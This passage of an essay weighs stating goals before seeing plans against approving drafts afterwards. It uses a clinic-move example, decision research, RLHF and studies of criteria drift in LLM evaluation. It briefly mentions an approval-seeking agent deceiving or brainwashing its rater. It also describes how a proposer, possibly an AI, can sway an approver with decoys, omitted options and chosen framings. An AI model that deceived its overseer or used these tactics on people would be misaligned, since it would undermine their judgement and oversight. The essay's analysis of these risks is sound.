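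An agent that seeks a high rating might also get one by deceiving the person who gives it. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) discusses a remedy that the researcher Abram Demski described in 2018. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's proposed method for building such agents.) The agent should evaluate each plan by the person's current judgement, before the plan has affected them. A plan to brainwash Hugh would then score badly, because Hugh objects to it now.

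The 2026 essay raises two difficulties with this. An agent considers far too many plans for a person to inspect, so developers would have to train a substitute for the person, which might come to judge plans differently than the person would. The person also can't evaluate plans they don't understand. Constructed preferences add a further problem. If the clinic manager forms a view of a plan only on seeing it, the agent has no existing view to consult, although the manager would presumably still object to trickery.

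### Recognising behaviour that nobody can specify

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on the idea that people can recognise good behaviour without being able to specify or demonstrate it. One of their examples is a robot that scrambles eggs. It is unclear how to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to score how well it did, but the robot's user can see whether the eggs are scrambled.

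Their method was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. While an AI agent played a video game or controlled a simulated robot, a person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. If the model that learns from these answers gives two clips total scores of *S₁* and *S₂*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

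*P* = exp(*S₁*) / (exp(*S₁*) + exp(*S₂*)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The researchers used about an hour of human feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it was unclear how to write a suitable reward formula by hand.

This success is good evidence that people can convey through comparisons what they find hard to put into code. It is weaker evidence that people have stable preferences. The formula scores each clip independently of the other, whereas people valued Hsee's music dictionaries differently when they saw them side by side. The method also discards every pair that a person marks as impossible to compare, so gaps in people's preferences disappear from the data.

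Christiano and colleagues gave the raters a one- or two-sentence description of each task before showing them any clips, so the raters didn't rely on recognition alone either. Their comparisons filled in the details of a stated goal. In *Learning from human preferences*, Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017) present the method as a step towards removing "the need for humans to write goal functions", because a simple or slightly wrong version of a complex goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. A goal function is a formula, and someone who can't write one for a backflip can still ask for a backflip. Today's AI systems can act on such a request directly, so the difficulty of writing formulas is no longer much of a reason to avoid stating goals in words.

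More recent work disputes the premise that people's comparisons and ratings reveal what they want. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that ratings can be inconsistent and that annotators can interpret the same word differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. All three may answer consistently, so asking them again wouldn't reveal that they are judging different things.

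Some developers have meanwhile moved back towards written criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained language models by having another model score their answers against a checklist for each prompt. They objected that rewards learned from human preferences are opaque and can pick up irrelevant patterns. A checklist lets people see what counts towards the score, but its author can still leave something out, and a word like "helpful" is as ambiguous there as in an instruction to annotators.

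Together, these sources support the following argument for ex post approval:

1. Approvers often can't say how much of one thing they would give up for another until they compare concrete plans, and some objectives occur to them only then, as Lindblom argued.
2. People also discover goals by acting, as March argued, so the goals they write today may not be the ones they come to hold.
3. People can recognise good results that they couldn't have specified, as Christiano and colleagues assumed.
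4. A proposer who follows incomplete or mistaken criteria may produce a plan that satisfies them but that the approver doesn't want, which is the danger Amodei and colleagues describe.
5. Approvers should therefore leave most of their direction until they can judge drafts.

### Stating goals before seeing the options

Keeney argued for stating goals first in his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*. Most people, he argued, start a decision by looking at the available alternatives, which anchor their thinking. They compare these and overlook others that might serve them better. People who start with their values can use them to design new alternatives.

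For example, a manager who starts with plans A and B will ask whether avoiding six days of closure is worth £100,000. A manager who starts by writing "patients should not go long without seeing a clinician" might ask whether the clinic could borrow nearby rooms during the move. Neither plan includes this option, which could make a 10-day closure almost harmless.

A goal must be fairly specific to be useful. *Ends and Means in Planning* describes an end as an image of a future state of affairs, which may be too vague to guide a choice until the planner puts it in "operational" terms. "Keep disruption low" doesn't favour either plan until the manager decides whether disruption means closed days, missed appointments or complaints. Stating objectives explicitly can also reveal conflicts between them. *When Values Conflict* gives the example of some government programmes increasing irrigated farmland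 while others take land out of cultivation. Officials who approved each programme separately might not notice the conflict.

Goals stated in advance may also limit the proposer's power. A proposer can influence the outcome without changing what the approver wants, simply by leaving a plan out. Suppose the manager firmly values each avoided day of closure at £20,000, and the proposer knows of a plan D that costs £240,000 and closes the clinic for 5 days. In thousands of pounds, the full costs are:

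| Plan | Price | Closure at 20 per day | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10 days = 200 | 400 |
| B | 300 | 4 days = 80 | 380 |
| D | 240 | 5 days = 100 | 340 |

D is the best of the three plans for any rate between £8,000 and £60,000 a day. If the proposer presents only A and B, the manager will choose B, and the proposer will sell a plan that costs £60,000 more than D. Formal models of agenda control similarly show that proposers can gain from choosing what others vote on.

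With a written rate, the manager could ask other builders for any plan with a full cost below £380,000, instead of asking only which of the two drafts is better. The manager still wouldn't know from the rate alone that D exists.

If the manager's preferences aren't firm, a proposer who picks the options partly picks the preference as well. The argument for stating goals first is therefore:

1. Plans matter only as means to something the approver values, as Keeney holds.
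2. People who start from the available plans tend to overlook both objectives and better plans.
3. The plans that people see can change what they prefer.
4. Proposers choose which plans approvers see, and their interests may differ from the approver's.
5. Approvers should therefore write down their criteria before they see any drafts.

### Gaps in both arguments

Even if approvers form their preferences when they see plans, they don't necessarily form them well. A manager might come to prefer plan B because it avoids six days of closure, or because the proposer printed it on better paper.

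Lindblom's argument also makes it hard to say what a bad choice would be. He held that officials define their objectives through the policies they choose. If so, their choices can't conflict with their objectives, and the claim that people judge plans better than they can specify them becomes true by definition, so it gives approvers no reason to trust their judgement. Lindblom recognised part of this problem in a footnote, where he concluded that the rationality of a decision on complex public policy may depend on how accurately the decision-maker predicts its outcome. By that standard, his method works only if officials predict well, which is a separate ability from recognising what they value.

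The approver's later satisfaction doesn't settle the matter either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happens most often when their initial preferences are weak. A manager who started without a firm preference might therefore be happy a month later with whichever plan they approved.

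The lack of a trade-off rate also favours drafts less than it first appears. A manager who doesn't know what a day of closure is worth still won't know its worth when the drafts arrive. The drafts help by narrowing the question to days 5 to 10. But someone who knew roughly which closures were feasible could ask the manager that narrower question in writing before showing any complete plan. Lindblom's argument is stronger against ranking values in general than against answering specific questions in advance.

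The case for stating goals first has a similar gap. Keeney claims that alternatives matter only as means, which explains why a plan is worth choosing but not what people should think about first. A manager who remembers travel time only after reading a draft can still use travel time to judge every plan. Keeney himself accepts moving back and forth between values and alternatives.

Goals written in advance can also be influenced, since writing them down is a form of elicitation too. Kanwal and Tran call elicitation "itself an intervention in preference formation". A form with boxes for cost, time and risk will prompt the manager to think about those three. A manager who has just left a budget meeting will probably start with cost. The encyclopedia entry *Charles E. Lindblom* describes his later idea of "circularity", in which elites shape what citizens ask of them. That influence comes before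 anyone has proposed a policy. An AI system that helped the manager write goals and then drafted the plans could influence both stages.

The source of the influence still matters. A budget meeting may push the manager towards cheaper plans, but it probably won't favour one builder's bid, whereas a proposer's choice of drafts can. Stating goals first therefore has an advantage if it replaces influence from an interested party with influence from people who have no stake in the result. The advantage is much smaller if the proposer also supplies the form.

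Drafts can also influence people for good reasons. A manager who learns from plan B that a 4-day closure is possible may reasonably become less willing to accept 10 days. Anyone who wants to protect approvers from influence has to distinguish this kind of learning from being swayed by a page's layout.

Stating criteria can even help a proposer charge more. Suppose the manager tells a builder who could do plan B for £300,000 that each avoided day is worth £20,000. At that rate, plan A has a full cost of £400,000, so the builder can raise the price of B to £319,000, for a full cost of £399,000, and still win. Managers can avoid this by writing down their rate but keeping it private, which still protects their judgement. An AI proposer with no stake in the price would need to know the criteria to draft good plans, but it might then follow their wording without serving their purpose.

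### Four questions for the evidence

Logic alone can't decide between the two arguments, because both rely on claims about how people behave. They differ on four questions that researchers can test:

1. **Do people recognise objectives that they can't list?** The case for approval needs them to do so, and needs drafts to bring out objectives that a checklist or a second attempt at listing would miss. If people can list nearly everything that matters to them, they have less reason to wait.
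2. **How strongly do option sets change preferences?** If a proposer can predictably reverse someone's choice by adding or removing a plan, the choice is a poor guide to what that person wants. If such effects are small, or disappear when one plan is clearly better, the proposer has less power than the case for stating goals first assumes.
3. **Do people pick plans that work?** Lindblom's standard of accurate prediction depends on this. Better criteria would help here only if they directed attention to signs of whether a plan will succeed.
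4. **Does stating criteria first protect the judgement?** Written goals might make approvers harder to sway and quicker to notice what a draft leaves out. They might also make approvers reject good plans for failing a poorly chosen test, or might have little effect because people reinterpret their goals to fit the draft they like.

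## Whether people recognise objectives they cannot list

Most of the evidence on whether people forget objectives that matter to them comes from experiments with lists. More recently, researchers have watched people work out their criteria while judging AI outputs.

### Listing about half of what matters

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students about decisions that the students were making or had recently made. The procedure had four steps:

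1. The students listed every objective that was relevant to the decision.
2. They read a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticked the ones that mattered to them.
3. They matched the objectives they had written to the ones they had ticked. A ticked objective with a match counted as self-generated, and one without a match counted as recognised.
4. They ranked or rated the importance of objectives they had ticked.

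| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choosing an MBA programme (already made) | Choosing an MBA programme (already made) | Choosing a summer internship (under way) |
| Students in the analysis | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Items on the master list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Average self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Average recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In each study, slightly more than half of the objectives the students ticked were ones they had left out of their own lists. Recognised objectives significantly outnumbered self-generated ones only in Study 1, so it is safer to say that people missed about half of their objectives than that they missed most of them.

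Many of the missing objectives were important. In Study 1, 10% of students had not listed the objective they later ranked first. Bond and colleagues suspected that people might overrate objectives they remembered writing, so in Study 2 they waited about a week before asking for the rankings. This time 35% had not listed their top objective, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

Students in Study 3 did no better, even though they had a week to think, received a reminder halfway through and could consult other people. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the recognised objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed themselves 7.4.

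Keeney had found a similar gap at Seagate, then the world's largest maker of disk drives. Seagate had bought about a dozen software firms and wanted to combine them into one company. He interviewed 12 executives about the new company's objectives, spending about an hour with each. He prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they produced 39 specific objectives. On average, each executive had named 14 of these (36%), and only one had named more than half.

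The executives agreed as a group that the combined list represented what the company wanted. Group agreement is a weaker test than ticking a list in private, because few people would object to a colleague's objective in front of them. Executives with different jobs may also have concentrated on different parts of the business without forgetting the rest.

### What a tick can mean

Bond and colleagues took the ticks as evidence that the students had objectives they failed to recall. But a list can also give people new objectives. A student who had never thought about leadership might read "Helps me develop my leadership skills", find the idea attractive and tick it. That student would have constructed the preference while reading the list rather than recognised one they already had.

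Other students may have ticked whatever sounded respectable. Study 3 included a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", which no student had mentioned, and the students gave it an average of only 2.9 out of 9. The low score suggests that they were paying attention to what they rated. But the objective appeared only at the rating stage, after they had finished ticking, so it can't show how many irrelevant items they would have ticked. Testing that would have required bogus items on the master list.

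Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous, and that people who ticked an objective for show would be unlikely to rate it highly. They also asked everyone to rate an ordinary objective that only five students had ticked. It averaged 4.7, well below the 6.8 for recognised objectives. The ratings are consistent with the ticks, but a student who found an objective attractive on the master list would probably still find it attractive five days later, whether or not it had mattered to them before.

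The counts also depend on how finely the master list divides objectives. The internship list had separate items for improving one's résumé, becoming more attractive for full-time jobs, working at a respected company and making contacts. A student who had written "help my career" could tick all four, and any that they did not match to their own entry would count as recognised but not listed. Bond and colleagues think that students tended to match too generously, which would hide omissions. One student, for example, matched having a multicultural group of co-workers to having opportunities to interact with senior managers. But they didn't separate objectives that people value for themselves from those that are only means to something else, so some omissions may have been other ways to reach a goal that the student had already listed.

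Students in Study 1 also wrote an average of 1.8 objectives that were not on the master list, and the analysis left these out. Including them would reduce the share of objectives that students missed from 56% to 49%.

These doubts make the gap smaller but probably don't remove it. Even if students in Study 2 ticked half of their recognised objectives only because the objectives sounded good, they would still have missed about 37% of those that really mattered to them.

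A fuller list of objectives may not lead to a better decision. Bond and colleagues cite Nutt (1998), who linked wider sets of criteria to better decisions in organisations, but they acknowledge that their own studies offer "no direct evidence" on this.

The students also recognised objectives on a list that named each one outright, whereas a plan may contain only a fact that bears on an objective, such as the clinic's new address. Keeney recommends thinking about the pros and cons of particular alternatives to find more objectives, so drafts may well help. But Bond and colleagues report that Leon (1999) found that people represented a decision more fully when they started from values than from alternatives. This evidence favours a checklist over a draft for a manager who mainly wants to avoid forgetting things.

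### Warnings, categories and examples

People can also recover some missing objectives without seeing a list or a plan. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for choosing an internship, and the students listed 6.39 on average. The researchers then asked them to add more, in one of six ways. One group only reviewed their lists. The other five groups first read a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

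| Request | Average number added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, and add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, and add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, with four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

Students who read the warning added about five times as many objectives as those who only reviewed their lists. Most students in the review group apparently thought they had finished. Across all the groups, students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones (7.23 and 7.28 out of 9). Asking students for more objectives also led them to add more, though some may have invented objectives to reach the target. Category names made no reliable difference once students had read the warning.

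A smaller experiment better shows how much of the gap a second attempt can close. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic first listed, on average, 9.6 of the 21.9 objectives that they later ticked on a master list. When they tried again under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", they added another 2.9. This closed about a quarter of the gap and left 9.4 objectives that they recognised only when they saw the master list.

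Category headings were less useful when people received them with the first request. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, those given headings at the start listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those given a blank page. But both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed. Bond and colleagues think the headings led students to write more specific objectives, but not more complete lists.

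Other students in the same experiment, who began with four sample objectives including the school's reputation and ranking, did worse. They later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives that they had missed. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes it harder to recall the rest.

Draft plans might also make it harder for people to think of objectives the drafts leave out. A draft that discusses cost, closure and staffing gives the manager three examples of objectives, which could make travel time harder to think of than if the manager had started with a blank page. Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own list before consulting anyone else's, and it would make sense to do the same before reading a draft.

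They attribute the omissions partly to narrow thinking. In a preliminary survey, students listed their objectives for buying a poster, ticked objectives on a fuller list, and then explained why they had missed some. About 49% said, in effect, that they had focused on too few aspects of the decision, and 36% that they had not thought hard enough.

Bond and colleagues also looked for narrow thinking in their 2008 data. They sorted each master list into four categories and ranked each student's categories by how many objectives the student had listed in them. In Study 1, students had listed an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category and 0.58 in their emptiest. The researchers expected 1.84 and 1.36 if category made no difference.

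This is weak evidence, because ranking the categories afterwards creates a gap between them even when there is no pattern. If a student ticked 14 objectives, in categories of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and had listed 6 of them at random, the category with the most listed objectives would contain about 2.5 on average and the one with the fewest about 0.6. These averages are close to the actual result.

### Recognising one's own way of judging

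Someone who can't state a trade-off rate may still recognise it. To study this, researchers first need to work out what rate a person is using. Suppose the clinic manager gives each of 30 imaginary plans a score out of 100. If the scores fall by an average of 1 point for each extra £10,000 of cost and 2 points for each extra day of closure, the manager is treating a day of closure as equivalent to £20,000 of cost. Psychologists call these weights a judgement policy, and they can estimate it from the scores even if the manager would have said that a day is worth £5,000.

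The weights that people state often match their judgements poorly, which many researchers took as a sign that people don't know how they judge. In studies published in 1989 and 1992, the psychologists Reilly and Doherty instead had students judge a series of cases and later look for their own policy in a set that included other people's. Many could find it. This suggests that some people know more about how they judge than they can put into numbers.

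*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), a later study, suggests a less flattering explanation. Researchers showed 32 British family doctors sets of policies describing how they and other doctors prescribed. Some policies came from the doctors' own descriptions and others from a statistical analysis of their decisions. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had calculated.

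A second study recorded which information 30 family doctors looked at while making prescribing decisions. The doctors' ratings of how much each piece of information influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected their decisions. They may have known what they paid attention to without knowing how much it influenced them. Similarly, a manager who spent half an hour on the closure dates might recognise a policy that puts closure first as their own, even if cost had determined their decision.

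Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such studies compare two reconstructions of a person's policy, one from their decisions and one from their own description. Either reconstruction could be wrong. For instance, if all the cheaper plans in the manager's set also had longer closures, a statistician would struggle to separate the weight the manager gave to cost from the weight given to closure length, however well the manager understood both.

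Even clear success on these tests would only weakly support ex post approval. The students recognised a description of how they judged, which is closer to choosing among stated criteria than to approving a plan. A person can also recognise a policy as their own and dislike it. If the manager's scores implied that a closed day was worth only £2,000, the manager might accept that they had been scoring this way and decide to change it.

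### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) came closer to the approver's situation by studying people as they judged actual outputs. They recruited nine practitioners who built products with AI language models. In the standard task, a model had picked out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. It had been instructed not to extract hashtags. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs as good or bad and choose criteria, which a tool called EvalGen turned into automatic checks.

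The practitioners' criteria changed as they graded outputs, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began with a rule that everything the model picked out should be a proper noun. After seeing how outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of what it picked out be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the model should be allowed to name Nike when the tweet had said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

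A practitioner who adds a criterion may have recognised an objective that was missing from their list. Loosening a criterion is harder to interpret, because the practitioner may have realised that the rule was too strict or may have lowered their standards to match what the model could produce.

The clinic manager could face the same problem. Suppose they begin with the rule that no urgent appointment may be cancelled, find that both drafts cancel a few, and decide that keeping most urgent appointments is enough. If no builder could do better, the manager has learned something about what is possible. But if the proposer left out a plan that would have kept every urgent appointment, that omission has lowered the manager's standard.

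Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. Nine practitioners in one short session are too few to establish this, and the study had no group that wrote criteria without seeing outputs. Other researchers have since made that kind of comparison. Some of the practitioners' comments support the conclusion. One who graded outputs before choosing criteria discovered rules that were missing from the model's instructions. Another, who chose criteria without grading first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing.

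Other results support using lists. Seven of the nine participants asked for suggested criteria before they had graded anything, and eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the AI's suggestions matched what they wanted. They recognised these criteria on a list, much as the business students had.

It is also unclear whether the practitioners' criteria would eventually have settled. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria depended on which outputs people happened to see. They compare the practitioners to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they come across common mistakes. Even consistent grades wouldn't prove that the criteria had settled, since one practitioner twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

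In a follow-up, *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in other kinds of work. They watched 12 practitioners refine the scores that a language model had given to simulated patients, essays, products or résumés. The practitioners discovered their criteria gradually as they looked at the scored records, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" This shows that criteria drift isn't confined to tweets. However, the study isn't an independent replication, since Shankar worked on both, and like the earlier study it had no comparison group.

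Chopra and colleagues then built Attune, a tool that compares records in pairs and derives scoring criteria from the results. Eight experts in fields such as healthcare and law quickly came to trust these criteria. Their trust is encouraging for the tool, but people may also trust a plausible criterion that had never mattered to them, just as the students may have ticked objectives that were new to them.

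People's ratings can change because their standards have changed or because the work has. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to separate the two. The same people rated ideas in two waves, and the researchers used control ideas to measure how each person's standard had moved. If someone gave a control idea 5 in the first wave and 6 in the second, the researchers would subtract 1 from that person's second-wave ratings of AI-generated ideas, so a new idea rated 7 would count as a 6. An approver could do something similar by regrading one old draft after every few new ones, to check whether the drafts were improving or the approver was getting more lenient.

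### Omissions that people barely notice

A person can recognise an objective only if something brings it to mind, and a plan that leaves the objective out may not do so. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people notice omissions. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. The one in the study covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

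Some people saw the full tree, and others saw one without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. People who saw the full tree put 39% of failures under those three branches combined and 7.8% under "all other problems". If people who saw the shorter tree had noticed what was missing, they should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there.

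Experienced mechanics did better, but they also failed to allow fully for what was missing, increasing "all other problems" by about half as much as they should have. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were likewise more accurate, but still did not adjust completely. A manager who has moved a clinic before would probably notice more omissions in a plan, but might still miss some.

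People also thought a branch of the tree was more important when Fischhoff and colleagues presented it as two separate branches. A proposer who wants to emphasise closure could likewise describe lost appointments and idle staff under separate headings, without adding any information about either.

Psychologists have disagreed about why people fail to allow for missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

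- **Availability:** causes that are not on the page don't come to mind.
- **Ambiguity:** people are unsure where a cause belongs, so they may count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches.
- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes.

They found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity added to it when the designer couldn't make the categories clear. Credibility, or how much people trusted the tree, explained none of the effect. Since the missing causes did not come to mind, telling the manager to distrust the proposer may do little good unless it also leads the manager to search for what is missing. The warning that Bond and colleagues gave their students did lead to such a search, but it also told the students that they could expect to find more.

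The people in these fault-tree experiments were estimating how often different causes occur, not deciding what they valued. Someone with a strong interest in an objective might notice that it is missing more readily than a driver notices that a diagram has no branch for the ignition. For example, a patient who depends on the bus would probably look for the new address straight away.

Suppose plans A and B move the clinic to different addresses, and neither mentions patients' travel time. A manager who drives to work may not notice the omission, because comparing the plans side by side shows only how they differ in cost and days closed. At £20,000 for each closed day, B beats A by £20,000. But if B's address adds 10 minutes to each of 24,000 visits a year, patients will lose 4,000 hours annually. Valuing their time at just £5 an hour would cancel B's advantage in the first year, and A would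 be ahead from then on.

A manager who had written "patients can get here easily" before the drafts arrived would have had a reason to check the addresses. But the business students left out about half of what mattered to them, even with a week to think, so the manager could easily have overlooked ease of access too, as the plans did.

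## How far the options on offer change what people prefer

A proposer can influence the clinic manager by leaving an objective out of the drafts or by adding a plan, even one the manager would never choose. Marketing researchers have studied the effect of adding options since the early 1980s, mostly with consumer goods. They found large effects in some settings and none in others. They usually measured a single choice, so most of their results don't show whether any change in people's preferences lasted.

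### A plan that nobody should choose

Suppose the proposer wants the manager to approve plan B, and adds plan B2, which costs £320,000 and closes the clinic for 5 days. B2 is worse than B on both cost and closure, but it closes the clinic for 5 fewer days than A. An option that is worse in every respect than one other option in the set, but not than all of them, is a decoy. Researchers call the option that beats it in every respect the target (here B) and the remaining option the competitor (here A).

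If the manager has a fixed trade-off rate *r*, B2 should make no difference. Its full cost, in thousands of pounds, is 320 + 5*r*, which is 20 + *r* more than B's 300 + 4*r*.

| Value of avoiding one closed day | Plan A | Plan B | Plan B2 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 340 | 370 | A |
| 20 | 400 | 380 | 420 | B |
| 30 | 500 | 420 | 470 | B |

The manager never chooses B2 and still switches from A to B at £16,667 a day. The same is true of a manager who counts some days as costlier than others, provided that the value of each plan doesn't depend on which other plans are available. Most theories of choice therefore predict that adding an option cannot raise the share of people who choose an existing one, a condition called regularity. If 50 out of 100 managers choose B over A, no more than 50 should choose B after B2 is added.

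### Decoys, compromises and contrasts

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed that people violate this condition. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, each described by two numbers. In one problem, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy cost $3.00 and had the same rating as the $2.60 beer, so it was a worse buy.

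Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, although students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time. The gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Decoys that were worse than the target only on the target's weaker attribute raised its share by 13 points. Decoys like B2, which were worse on both attributes, raised it by 8 points, perhaps because students had to compare two numbers to see that the decoy was worse.

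These figures compare different groups of students. The effect was much smaller within the same people. When 93 students made the choices again two weeks later without the decoys, they chose the target 53% of the time, compared with 56% when a decoy was present. Huber and colleagues thought that many students had repeated their earlier answers. Students switched between target and competitor in 109 cases. In 63% of these, they chose the target with the decoy and the competitor without it. In the other 37% they did the reverse, so much of the switching was ordinary inconsistency.

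A decade later, Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context*, reported 22 experiments on how other options affect a choice, many using real products or catalogue pages. In one, people could keep $6 or trade it for an elegant Cross pen, and 36% took the pen. When the researchers also offered an unattractive pen, 2% chose that one and the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46%. The evidence for this rise was weak (*p* < .10), but the share choosing a discounted microwave oven also rose, from 43% to 60%, when the researchers added another oven from the same maker with a much smaller discount. Everyone had looked at both ovens beforehand, so they learned nothing new about the market when the second was added.

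An added option can also help a product by making it the middle one. Simonson and Tversky offered people two Minolta cameras, at $169.99 and $239.99, and each got half the choices. Another group could also choose a $469.99 model:

| Camera | Share when people saw two | Share when people saw three |
|---|---|---|
| $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| $469.99 | Not offered | 21% |

Adding the most expensive camera cost the cheapest one more than half its share, although the new camera was more like the $239.99 one and would be expected to take buyers mainly from it. Simonson and Tversky's explanation is that people weigh an option's disadvantages more heavily than its advantages. The middle option has only small disadvantages compared with either neighbour, whereas each extreme has a large one compared with the other. Plan C, at £500,000 and 3 days, could help B in this way. Unlike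 B2, C is better than B in one respect, and a few managers might choose it.

Adding a middle option can draw people mainly from the cheapest one. When people chose between a $39.99 cassette player and a $149.99 one, they split almost evenly. After Simonson and Tversky added a player at $64.99, only 9% chose the cheapest, while 43% still chose the most expensive. Similar results for binoculars and dental insurance suggest that people avoid the lowest quality on offer more than the highest price. In the clinic, this would count against plan A, which is the cheapest and has the longest closure.

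An extreme option can change what people choose even when it isn't available. In one experiment, people chose between calculator batteries that lasted 12 and 14 hours, where longer-lasting batteries were more likely to corrode. 34% chose the 14-hour battery when they also saw a 10-hour battery that they couldn't have, and 60% chose it when the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours, which put the 14-hour one in the middle. Unavailable decoys, by contrast, had no consistent effect. A proposer might therefore gain something by describing plan C and adding that the builders can no longer offer it.

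Simonson and Tversky also found that people judge a trade-off by comparing it with others. Moving from A to B costs £16,667 for each day avoided. That looks like good value when moving from A to B2 costs £24,000 a day and moving from B to C costs £200,000 for a single day.

People can judge a trade-off by comparing it with those they saw in earlier choices. In one experiment, people first chose between computers for which extra memory cost either $4 or 50 cents per kilobyte, and later all chose between computers for which it cost $2. Of those who had seen the high price, 52% chose more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen the low one. They may have sensibly inferred what memory was worth. In another experiment, people chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or discs. After seeing gifts in which each coupon took the place of $5 in cash, 73% chose gifts with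 more cash and fewer coupons, compared with 47% of those who had seen a rate of $15. Sensible inference is a less convincing explanation here, because the earlier rates contained no information about how much a person would enjoy a book.

Rejected drafts may therefore still influence an approver. A manager who has turned down plans costing £50,000 for each avoided day may find £16,667 cheap, and may think they have learned what a day should cost. If the proposer drafted the expensive plans to make later ones look cheap, the manager has learned only which prices the proposer chose to show.

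### Numbers, photographs and real purchases

By 2014 dozens of articles had reported decoy effects. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, pointed out that nearly all of them used numbers to describe every option, such as a television with a picture quality of 7.3. Real shoppers look at the picture. In 19 studies, Frederick and colleagues let people taste drinks, look at photographs of hotel rooms and views from apartments, or choose between films and snacks they might already know. They found no significant decoy effect in any of the studies.

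Other experiments kept the options the same and changed only how people saw them. In one with 791 people, the target was a 28% chance of winning $33, the competitor was a 73% chance of $12, and the decoy was a 28% chance of $30. When people read the probabilities as numbers, the decoy raised the target's share from 21% to 37%. When they saw each probability as the shaded part of a wheel, the target's share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it.

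Frederick and colleagues found the same contrast with televisions. Adding a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as a number. When people saw sample images instead, adding the decoy lowered the target's share from 53% to 35%. That fall was not quite statistically significant, and it did not recur in a follow-up with about 4,000 people. There, the decoy again raised the target's share only when quality was given as a number.

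| How people learned about the options | Tests | Significant decoy effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers with pictures or descriptions | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute tasted, seen or described without numbers | 27 | 0 |

Frederick and colleagues suggest that people need numbers to compare how much of one thing they get in exchange for another. Someone can work out that one plan costs more per avoided day than another, but can't tell from two photographs how much extra quality each dollar buys. A poor option may also make the good one it resembles less appealing. When the researchers added a half-strength grape drink to a choice between normal grape and cherry, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, though this result also just missed statistical significance.

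They also repeated several well-known experiments and failed to find the effects. They ran the pen experiment with 518 people at a picnic, more than twice the original number, but the choice was hypothetical, whereas Simonson and Tversky had given some participants the pen or the money. They also repeated an experiment on magazine subscriptions. In the original, with 59 MBA students, the share choosing print and web access together rose from 43% to 72% when print alone was also offered for the same price as both. Among more than 250 picnickers, the share was 26% without the print-only option and 23% with it.

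The effect's discoverers replied in 2014 that nobody should expect it when people already have strong preferences or can't easily see that one option is worse than another. This is a fair account of when decoys should work, but in giving it they concede much of Frederick and colleagues' argument, because shoppers often have strong preferences and often can't rank products at a glance.

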